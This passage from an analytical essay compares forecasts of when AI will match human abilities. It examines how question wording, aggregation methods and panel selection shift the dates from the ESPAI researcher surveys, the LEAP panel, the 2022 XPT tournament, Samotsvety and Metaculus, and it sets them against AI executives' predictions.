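The idea that respondents answered a question about adoption rather than feasibility is harder to dismiss. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds more like a state of the economy than a technical achievement, so a researcher who expects hospitals to resist robot surgeons for half a century could easily include that delay in their date. Some evidence against this comes from the questions about single occupations, which are in the same block and carry the same instruction to think of feasibility. Someone who misread FAOL would probably misread those too, yet most respondents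 who named years gave retail salespeople even odds of being automatable by 2043. They don't appear to have added many decades for slow employers, at least for that job, though perhaps they did for the professions with the strongest unions and licensing boards.

The questions that precede FAOL seem to be the most likely cause. Respondents in that block first dated the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and dated that, before finally dating FAOL. Someone who has just answered "mathematician, 80 years" can't sensibly give an earlier date for the automation of every occupation. HLMI respondents were not prompted to think of the hardest case, so they may have thought of tasks in general when they read "every task".

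In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an error of this kind, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. The HLMI dates show a trace of it, since researchers put HLMI 24 years away but put one task, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, 27 years away. (This isn't a strict contradiction, because machines could outdo mathematicians without solving any particular famous problem.) If the lead-in is the cause, the HLMI date is too early because respondents didn't think about the last few tasks, and the FAOL date may be the more considered one. But the FAOL date may also be too late, because people who have just been thinking of the hardest job to automate are poorly placed to judge how soon AI might do it.

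Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, which gives another way to estimate a date. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 years at that speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, the projection is for a typical area, and HLMI requires the slowest area to reach human level too. The closeness is therefore a reason to think that HLMI respondents had typical tasks in mind, as the lead-in explanation predicts, rather than support for the HLMI date.

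Nobody has directly tested the effect of the lead-in, because every FAOL respondent went through it. A future round could easily test this by giving half the respondents the FAOL question first.

The remaining explanation is careless answers. The 196 people whose probabilities fell over time were about 7% of all respondents, and in a question about what drives AI progress, so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected they had misunderstood it. But carelessness should add noise to the HLMI and FAOL answers about equally, not push one decades later than the other in three separate surveys. It can explain the gap only if people misread FAOL in a particular direction, which leads back to the other explanations.

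Adamczewski also looked at the probabilities that individual respondents' curves gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found a large cluster near zero and another near one. The answers about HLMI never divided so strongly. Both groups came from the same pool of people, so it is unlikely that the FAOL group contained two schools of thought about AI that were absent from the HLMI group. It seems more likely that some respondents treated FAOL as roughly the same as HLMI, while others understood it as something much further off.

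### Adamczewski's reanalysis

AI Impacts had calculated its earlier results with notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski wrote and published new code for the 2023 data and used it to try other ways of turning the answers into a date.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL remains after all of this because it appears in the raw answers. The raw medians for a 50% chance are 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL, a 50-year gap without any fitting or averaging. The published gap is larger, at 69 years, because it also includes the fixed-years answers and depends on how the team combined individual forecasts.

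The choice of curve matters little. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's three points but not always the third. About 15% of the fits are poor, though they miss only the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the averaged result barely changed.

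How the curves are combined matters much more. Simply averaging the years that people give doesn't work. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is 784,000 years, and because the team coded "never" as 100 million years, three such answers would be enough to produce that figure. Grace and colleagues instead take, for each calendar year, the mean of all the respondents' probabilities that the milestone has arrived by then. Adamczewski takes the median of those probabilities.

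The mean and median curves differ because opinion is lopsided. For early years, most people give a very low probability, but a minority give a high one and pull the mean up. For late years, a few firm doubters hold the mean down long after most people are nearly certain. The mean curve for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so it suggests less uncertainty about the date.

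Neither method is clearly right. Specialists often recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric method goes from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But the geometric method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, and many respondents did. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first, and found that the ordinary mean gives roughly what the geometric method would give if every answer below 10% counted as about 10% and every answer above 90% as about 90%. He considers this much capping drastic, particularly because half the respondents had to name years for exactly those two probabilities. Still, he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

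This choice affects the early end of the comparison with executives. 80,000 Hours put the researchers' 25% year at about 2032, six years after its figure for company leaders. That date is early largely because the published HLMI curve is a mean, which the optimistic minority pulls forward. Joining the median answers with straight lines gives a 25% year of about 2034 in the fixed-probabilities version and about 2040 in the fixed-years version, which would widen the gap to between 8 and 14 years.

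Adamczewski's most contentious step is to pool the two milestones. He argues that HLMI and FAOL are two framings of one question and should in principle get the same answer, so a single estimate ought to include both. He also worries that people given two headline figures may pick the one they like. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and the other 13 gave neither. Using equal weights for the milestones, median aggregation and flexible curves, he estimates a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

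These dates need careful interpretation because he made two changes at once: he pooled the FAOL answers with the HLMI answers, and he switched from the mean to the median. The pooled estimate reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the mean curve for HLMI alone (2110). Adding answers about a milestone that people expect much later can't have brought the date forward, so the switch to the median must have. Pooling is also a compromise between answers that can't both be right if the questions are equivalent. It doesn't correct the error if FAOL respondents misread their question, or if HLMI respondents forgot about the hardest tasks and were too optimistic.

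Adamczewski reports wide disagreement among respondents. The pooled estimate for 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents gave answers ranging from 1% to 60%. He recommends never reducing the survey to a single median year, and acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable because it changes so much with the framing.

His recalculation of the original method gives a median of 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the paper's 2116, and he doesn't explain the difference. For HLMI he gets 2047, the same as the paper. The FAOL curve is so flat near the median that a small change in its height moves the date by years. It climbs from 20% to 50% over 59 years, about half a percentage point a year, and then slows sharply, so six years correspond to at most about three percentage points. Small differences in data cleaning could account for that, as they did when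 Grace and colleagues' revisions moved the 2022 HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. A date like 2116 is therefore precise to a decade at best.

### How far wording moves the gap with executives

Each row of the table compares a different version of the researchers' October 2023 answer with the same range of dates from company leaders, 2027 to 2030.

| Researchers' answer | Median year | Years after the leaders' range |
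|---|---|---|
| HLMI, naming years | 2040 | 10–13 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 2047 | 17–20 |
| HLMI, naming probabilities | 2057 | 27–30 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled (Adamczewski) | 2073 | 43–46 |
| FAOL, recalculated (Adamczewski) | 2110 | 80–83 |
| FAOL, as published | 2116 | 86–89 |

Nobody's beliefs about AI change from one row to the next. Even without FAOL, the HLMI dates alone span 17 years, about as much as the raw gap between the researchers' 2047 and the executives' dates. No conversion of the researchers' answers to an executive's milestone can be more precise than that. For example, an estimated residual gap of five years would be too small to distinguish from the effect of asking for a probability instead of a year.

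The executives' dates fall before every median in the table, which suggests that some disagreement about AI would remain under any of these wordings, though how much is unclear. The survey is more reliable for comparisons in which the wording stays fixed, such as the change from 2022 to 2023, because any bias from the question affects both sides. Similarly, if researchers and forecasters answer the same question in the same format, most of the wording effect should cancel, provided the format affects both groups about equally. It may not, because forecasters who work with probabilities every week may be harder to sway than researchers who do so once for a $50 payment.

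## One definition put to researchers and forecasters

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel the same question about AGI. The two groups' median dates were only three years apart, and the superforecasters' median was earlier.

### Who is on the panel

The institute started LEAP in June 2025 and sends members five or six questions roughly every month. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat older questions from the second year on. Asking the same people again may help separate real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

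After three waves, the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) included 339 experts who had completed at least one survey, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute found the experts by listing people a policymaker might consult, such as the most-cited authors on AI, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and research staff at think tanks. Invitees could also recommend others.

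An "expert" on LEAP differs from a "researcher" in ESPAI, which invited people because they had published at certain AI venues. More than half of LEAP's experts work in economics or policy. The institute weights the four fields equally when it combines their answers, so technical AI experts account for about half of the result.

This mixture may matter less than expected. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant. The industry group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, so there is little sign that industry employees share their executives' early dates. But only 20 people came from these companies, and those waves didn't include the AGI question.

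Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. Ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from advanced AI, were twice as common among respondents (28%) as among invitees (14%). Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for such differences by raking, a polling method that adjusts how much each answer counts until the panel resembles the original lists in age, experience, affiliation and several other respects. The correction barely changed the results of the early waves, and it can't account for differences that nobody measured. For example, if economists who think AGI is nonsense ignore the invitation, giving more weight to the economists who responded won't make the panel represent that view.

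The superforecasters came from a list kept by the company Good Judgment Inc. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. They spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts, although the institute pays them $1,000 a year and the experts $2,000. The institute also gives prizes for accuracy, but these offer little incentive on a question about AGI, which most panelists don't expect to be settled for decades.

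### The definition in the eighth wave

LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- in every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
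- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Unlike ESPAI's questions, this definition specifies which workers the machines have to beat, namely people better than nine in ten of their colleagues. The standard is also tied to 2025, so it doesn't rise as professionals get better with the help of AI. LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in that it doesn't need a body, can leave a tenth of each job undone and can cost more than a person. But the definition keeps the word "every", and the 10% allowance applies within each occupation, so an AI that excelled in every office job but one would fall short.

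A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the AGI date differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human performance, drops the cost limit and no longer requires success in every occupation. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. It could beat the world's best people at 95% of office tasks but fail in one small profession, or beat the 90th percentile in every occupation without matching the best. The footnote is probably a loose summary, because the institute reports its results under the longer definition.

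The institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The panelists therefore forecast only indirectly when such a system would exist.

### From a conditional date to a median year

The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

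The 2050 figure is easy to mistake for the experts' median year, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Restoring that chance means multiplying:

P(agreement by *t*) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by *t*, given agreement before 2100).

With the experts' figures, every conditional probability shrinks to four fifths of its size.

| Year | If agreement comes before 2100 | Overall |
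|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. A curve that flattens as it rises would give a slightly earlier year, but any curve through the same points reaches 62.5% between 2050 and 2065. The same method puts the overall 25% year at about 2042. For superforecasters, the median is about 2054 if their curve rises after its midpoint as the experts' does.

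ESPAI's median years have no condition that the milestone arrives this century, so 2057 is the right figure to set beside them, not 2050.

The calculation has a weakness, because it multiplies the median of one set of answers by the median of another. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, with conditional medians of 2050, 2070 and 2040 respectively. The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP, so the calculation again gives 2057. But if each panelist's curve climbs after its midpoint as LEAP's does, their overall medians are about 2052, 2077 and the end of the century. The median of those three dates is 2077, twenty years later than the calculation gives.

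The error in this example is so large because the panelist who most doubts that AGI will come also gives the earliest date for it. Doubters seem more likely to give late dates, in which case the same person tends to be in the middle on both questions and the shortcut works well. An exact figure would require combining each panelist's two answers before taking the median. Without that, 2057 is a reasonable estimate that could be off by several years.

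The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates how much the panel's views vary, because it describes a typical expert's uncertainty and not the disagreement between experts. Across the questions in the first three waves for which panelists gave a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to individuals' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. If the AGI answers divide the same way, the total spread would be about 1.4 times (1/√0.49) as wide as the typical expert's, and the middle half of the panel's combined probability would cover about 37 years instead of 26.

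### An easier milestone with a later date

The LEAP experts' date for AGI, 2057, is ten years later than ESPAI's median for HLMI, although they answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. It is 17 years later than the 2040 given by the ESPAI respondents who, like LEAP's panelists, named years. One would expect LEAP's definition to bring the experts' date closer to the executives', because it leaves out physical work, which the survey milestones include and most executives' milestones don't. But the gap with the company leaders' range of 2027 to 2030 is 17–20 years using ESPAI's median and 27–30 using LEAP's date. At the 25% point, the gap is about six years with ESPAI and about 16 with LEAP.

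Part of the reason may be that LEAP asks when the milestone will be recognised. A system could meet both conditions inside a company well before the company sells it, and more time could pass before half of a large panel accepts that it beats strong professionals in every office job. Nobody is likely to test it in all of those jobs, so panelists would have to judge from whatever evidence they had. A majority might even agree too early because of impressive results in a few fields. A delay seems more likely, however, because outside observers were sceptical of the announcements of AGI in September 2026.

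The question also requires panelists to predict how other panelists will vote. By 2050 the panel will have different members, if it still exists, and someone who expects those members to resist declaring that AGI has arrived should give a later date, whatever they believe about AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the confusion a similar question caused in the first wave, when the institute asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios and at first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but that probability is about how the panel will vote.

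Recognition would have to lag by decades to account for the whole 27–30 years, and few people could overlook an AI better than most professionals at nearly all office work for that long. Other features of the question may also have pushed the date back. Like FAOL, it directs attention to occupations, and to all of them. Respondents also saw the year 2100 mentioned before they gave a date, which might have made 2050 feel early, much as the 50-year horizon may have done for some ESPAI respondents. And the panel includes economists and policy specialists, whereas ESPAI surveyed only people who had published AI papers. The comparison with ESPAI can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that AI researchers would give LEAP's milestone a later date than HLMI. It does show that leaving out physical work is not enough to bring an expert panel near the executives' dates.

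### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters were much further apart in 2022. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast long-term risks, working partly in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected the results relevant to AGI.

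The tournament had two AGI milestones. One required the philosopher Nick Bostrom to affirm that AGI exists, and the other required one system to pass four tests. The institute then sent participants a follow-up survey with other definitions, without the tournament's rewards or discussion. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. It defined "transformative AI" as a scenario in which the world economy exceeds its previous record by more than 15% in a single year.

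| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Four tests, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Four tests, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Follow-up: AGI as a full substitute for labour, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
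| Follow-up: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Follow-up: world economy grows over 15% in a year, by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Some of these figures come from few respondents. Only five AI specialists and about 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, and nine specialists gave dates for the four tests. The follow-up was larger, with 78 superforecasters and 23 specialists.

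Linear interpolation between the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 puts the superforecasters' median for Bostrom's verdict at about 2077, 17 years after their median for the four tests. For all experts, it is about 2056, ten years after their median for the tests. These differences could come entirely from the question format, so they don't establish that recognition takes a decade or more. Participants gave probabilities for fixed years when asked about Bostrom's verdict, but years for fixed probabilities when asked about the tests. In ESPAI, that change of format alone moved the HLMI median by 17 years in the same direction.

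The change of definition in the follow-up had a larger effect. On the same straight line, superforecasters gave Bostrom's verdict a little over a 40% chance by 2070, and experts gave it about 60%. For AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, the figures fall to 13% and 25%, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open. Many of the follow-up's respondents had not answered the question about Bostrom, so some of the drop may be due to the different respondents. Still, the results resemble those of ESPAI, whose combined curve gives FAOL about a 30% chance by 2070. Both forecasters and researchers seem to consider AI that can replace all labour remote, even when they expect something called AGI much sooner.

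Wording affected superforecasters too. The follow-up defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in a year. Yet every group gave such growth a higher probability by 2070, in a question about transformative AI, than by 2100, in a question about growth alone. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The inconsistency was smallest among superforecasters (3.8% by 2070 against 3% by 2100) and largest among AI specialists (15% against 5%). Practice with probabilities may therefore reduce the inconsistency, though it is also easier to keep it small when all the answers are close to zero.

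In their written arguments, participants with early dates extended the trend of the past few years and often cited the view that larger models would be enough to reach AGI. Those with late dates thought AGI would need a breakthrough, or pointed to 75 years of failed predictions about AI. Some participants also cited other forecasts, including the Metaculus medians and ESPAI's HLMI date, as reasons to expect AGI sooner. Forecasts from different groups are therefore not fully independent, and two groups may agree simply because they read the same forecasts.

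### Which forecasts shared a definition

Three of XPT's four tests match those in Metaculus's question on general AI: the two-hour Turing test, the questions across many subjects and the programming problems. For the fourth, Metaculus requires a robot to assemble a model car, whereas XPT used the Atari game from Metaculus's easier, "weakly general" question. 80,000 Hours treated the two definitions as the same when it compared the year by which superforecasters saw a 25% chance of general AI (2048) with Metaculus's (2027).

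This substitution should have made XPT's milestone easier. On October 31, 2022, the day the tournament's forecasts closed, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2028 for the weakly general question, which includes the Atari game, and 2040 for the harder one. They evidently didn't expect the game to be the bottleneck, so they would presumably have dated XPT's mixture of tests to about 2040 or earlier. The superforecasters dated it to 2060, at least about 20 years later than the Metaculus forecasters under nearly the same definition.

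That lets us separate two possible causes of the difference. By January 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was about 2031, 29 years before the superforecasters' 2060. About 20 years of that gap already existed in October 2022, when the same news about AI was available to everyone. The other nine or so came from the later change in Metaculus's forecast.

Samotsvety, a small team known for its results in forecasting competitions, used another definition. Its milestone is the development of a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics. In January 2023 the team gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which puts the median at about 2042. The superforecasters' 1% by 2030 isn't a fair comparison, because it refers to Bostrom's verdict. The four tests are a closer match because they also include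 an adversarial Turing test, and the superforecasters' probability for those didn't reach 5% until 2035. Samotsvety's test has a stronger human opponent, but its milestone has no exam questions, programming problems or video game, and it doesn't require anyone to announce the system. ChatGPT was also released between the two forecasts. These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since Samotsvety's 31% by 2030 is about six times the superforecasters' 5% by 2035. Forecasters with good records evidently don't all give late dates for AGI.

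| Forecasters | When | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2022 | Four tests, with the model car | 2040 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | Four tests, with the Atari game | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Four tests, with the Atari game | 2060 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Turing test against a well-advised person | About 2042 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Four tests, with the model car | 2032 |
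| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 2054 |

Only the two XPT rows share a definition exactly, as do the two LEAP rows and the two Metaculus rows.

The groups agree much more about whether AGI will come this century than about when. Superforecasters and experts in XPT, Samotsvety and both LEAP groups all gave their milestones a 75% to 85% chance of being reached by 2100. Most of their disagreement with each other, and their disagreement with the executives, is about the next few decades.

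### How superforecasters caught up with experts

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. In 2026, the LEAP figures for the panel making that judgment by 2050 come to roughly 44% for superforecasters and 40% for experts. The 25-percentage-point gap has closed and slightly reversed. The reversal is too small to mean much, though in the same wave superforecasters also predicted an earlier date than experts did for a benchmark of long software tasks.

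Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds faster than experts. In its first and eighth waves, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much and ended near where the experts' had started.

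The choice of experts may explain the rest. The institute recruited XPT's experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through blogs and Twitter, which probably attracted people who expected powerful AI soon. LEAP's experts come from broader lists, and the weighting reduces the share with ties to effective altruism to 12%. A broader panel would probably give later dates even if no expert had changed their mind.

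The agreement extends beyond AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in LEAP's ninth wave, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In 2022, by contrast, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

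### Why superforecasters can't stand in for Metaculus

LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same AGI question in the same month, and their medians differed by about three years. This would suggest that differing definitions explain almost all of the gap between researchers and forecasting platforms, but only if LEAP's superforecasters can represent those platforms.

That conclusion would be wrong, or at least unsupported, because superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd were recruited differently. Superforecasters were invited because of their past results, and LEAP pays them to answer whatever the institute asks. The Metaculus AGI medians that people quote come from an open crowd, whose members chose to answer that question. Metaculus makes a similar distinction among its own users. According to its *Pro Forecasters*, it uses its record of more than 11,000 resolved questions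 to select a team of proven forecasters for paying clients.

Forecasting records don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, despite their different long-term views. But Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did. That counts against the superforecasters' date of 2060 but doesn't show that the Metaculus crowd's date is right.

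In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters put AGI at 2054, about 22 years later than Metaculus's date of 2032. Some of that gap must come from the definitions. Metaculus's definition consists of four tests that a company can announce it has passed, which is very different from LEAP's requirement of better work in every office job and a majority vote. But superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd were already at least 20 years apart in 2022 on nearly the same tests, so differences between the forecasters could account for much of the gap. Metaculus could measure how much by putting LEAP's AGI question to its open crowd.

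## Executives' scenarios judged by outside panels

Executives rarely answer surveys, but other people can judge how likely their predictions are to come true. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The most ambitious resembles what some company heads expect. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts in the first three waves fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence.

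### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe slow, moderate and rapid progress. A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), reuses them and prints their full text. The table includes some examples from it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast improvements to solar cells or fusion parts, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months; cancer cures tailored to the patient |
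| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take an expert eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Working alone | Errands of up to an hour | Business projects lasting several days | Running a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
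| Robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do so at human speed in any American home | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

A system has one of these capabilities if it is about as reliable as people who do the task for a living and its computing costs no more than a 2025 professional would earn in the same time. It doesn't matter whether anyone uses the system, so the scenarios describe feasibility, as HLMI and FAOL do.

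For work done at a computer, the rapid scenario is close to Amodei's powerful AI. Both involve systems that outdo the best people, carry out research and manage long projects by themselves. The main difference is that the scenario includes robots, while powerful AI needs no body and only has to control existing machines. The scenario also allows more time than the executives did. In January 2025 Amodei expected systems better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman thought AGI would probably arrive before the US presidential term ends in January 2029.

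Other executives' claims fit less well. Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035 barely overlaps with the scenario's deadline, so he could give the scenario a low probability without contradicting himself. Musk went further than the scenario in August 2025, when he agreed with a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. That would require employers to adopt the technology as well as companies to build it.

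The scenarios' robotics conditions make one kind of future hard to classify. Suppose that by 2030 AI does research and runs companies as the rapid scenario describes, but robots still work only in American homes. That would meet Amodei's description of powerful AI, yet a panel asked for the best overall match might choose "moderate". Some respondents seem to have imagined such a future. Karger and colleagues report that people who departed from the literal descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. A forecast for the rapid scenario may therefore understate how likely people think powerful AI is.

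### The 23% result

In 2025 the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

An expected share of votes is not a probability, so the three imaginary panelists in the table can all answer 23% for the rapid scenario and still disagree about how likely it is to get the most votes.

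| Panelist | What the panelist expects | Expected share for rapid | Chance that rapid gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | AI will certainly end up nearer to moderate, and 23% of the panel will choose rapid anyway | 23% | 0% |
| Ben | A 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid, and otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| Cleo | A 40% chance that half the panel chooses rapid, with the rest split between the other two; otherwise 5% choose it | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23% | 40% |

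The possible range is wider still. With three options, the winner needs more than a third of the votes. If *S* is the share that chooses rapid, then

P(*S* > 1/3) ≤ E(*S*) / (1/3) = 3 × 0.23 = 69%.

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with any chance of winning from 0% to 69%.

Even this assumes that people average over the possible outcomes. Someone who instead reports the most likely outcome would answer differently, and Ben would write 0%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a volcano. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted again. A respondent who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%, so neither answer is close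 to the probability the respondent gives an eruption.

A member of the LEAP team at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities. When no outside fact can settle a question, the institute can treat the panel's later verdict as the truth and reward people for predicting it accurately. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't make a share of votes a probability. The critic had little success until another forum member, titotal, took up the argument with the institute. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and forum announcement, which now report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

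The institute had already accepted a simpler correction, which was to restore the words "best matching". Because the panelists had only three options, a future that falls a little short of the rapid scenario but is closer to it than to the moderate one counts as rapid, as does any future with even faster progress. The probability that rapid is the best match must therefore be at least as high as the probability that everything in its description comes true.

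The institute didn't accept the critic's original complaint that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress. The critic put the chance of that scenario's capabilities existing by the end of 2030 at less than 1 in 1,000, and noted that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who see so much progress labelled "slow" may raise their idea of normal progress. The LEAP team member replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that anyone who expected less progress could still choose it as the nearest match.

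Later evidence supports the institute on software, though not on robots. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would take. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. A model can manage longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time, so AI could probably already do about half of eight-hour jobs, more than four years before the slow scenario requires it. The scenario is therefore a reasonable lower option for software, but the labels may still have influenced the answers. If they pushed people towards faster progress, experts are even further from the executives than the survey suggests.

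### When the rapid scenario might arrive

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists when the rapid scenario would arrive. A date is easier to compare with the executives' statements than a probability for 2030, because it also shows how much later than 2030 some people expect the scenario. The institute's announcement mentions the question but doesn't report the dates panelists gave.

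The panel's other answers allow a rough check. In February 2026, LEAP asked about the scenarios again, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rapid scenario would best match the world at the end of 2030. In the eighth wave, the experts' overall forecast put the chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists below 20% until 2039.

These answers are hard to reconcile if "rapid" means the whole description comes true. The rapid scenario requires more than LEAP's definition of AGI, with higher standards for skill and cost and very capable robots. It should therefore be less likely than AGI by any given year, but the panel gives it a 20% chance nine years earlier. This may be partly because the AGI question requires a commercial product and a majority verdict. The looseness of "best match" probably explains more. If so, the experts' probability that AI will do everything in the rapid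 scenario by 2030 is well below 20%.

The eighth wave also covered the size of AI's eventual impact, on which experts and executives are closer. On Nate Silver's scale, the average expert gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would be a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Hassabis said in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. The average expert thus gave about a one-in-three chance of an impact of roughly that size, but by 2040, a decade after the rapid scenario's deadline.

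### What AI company employees expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour. The survey avoided the problem with the 2025 question by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030.

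| Group | People | Slow, average | Moderate, average | Rapid, average | Rapid, middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 6.7–20% |
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 5–20% |
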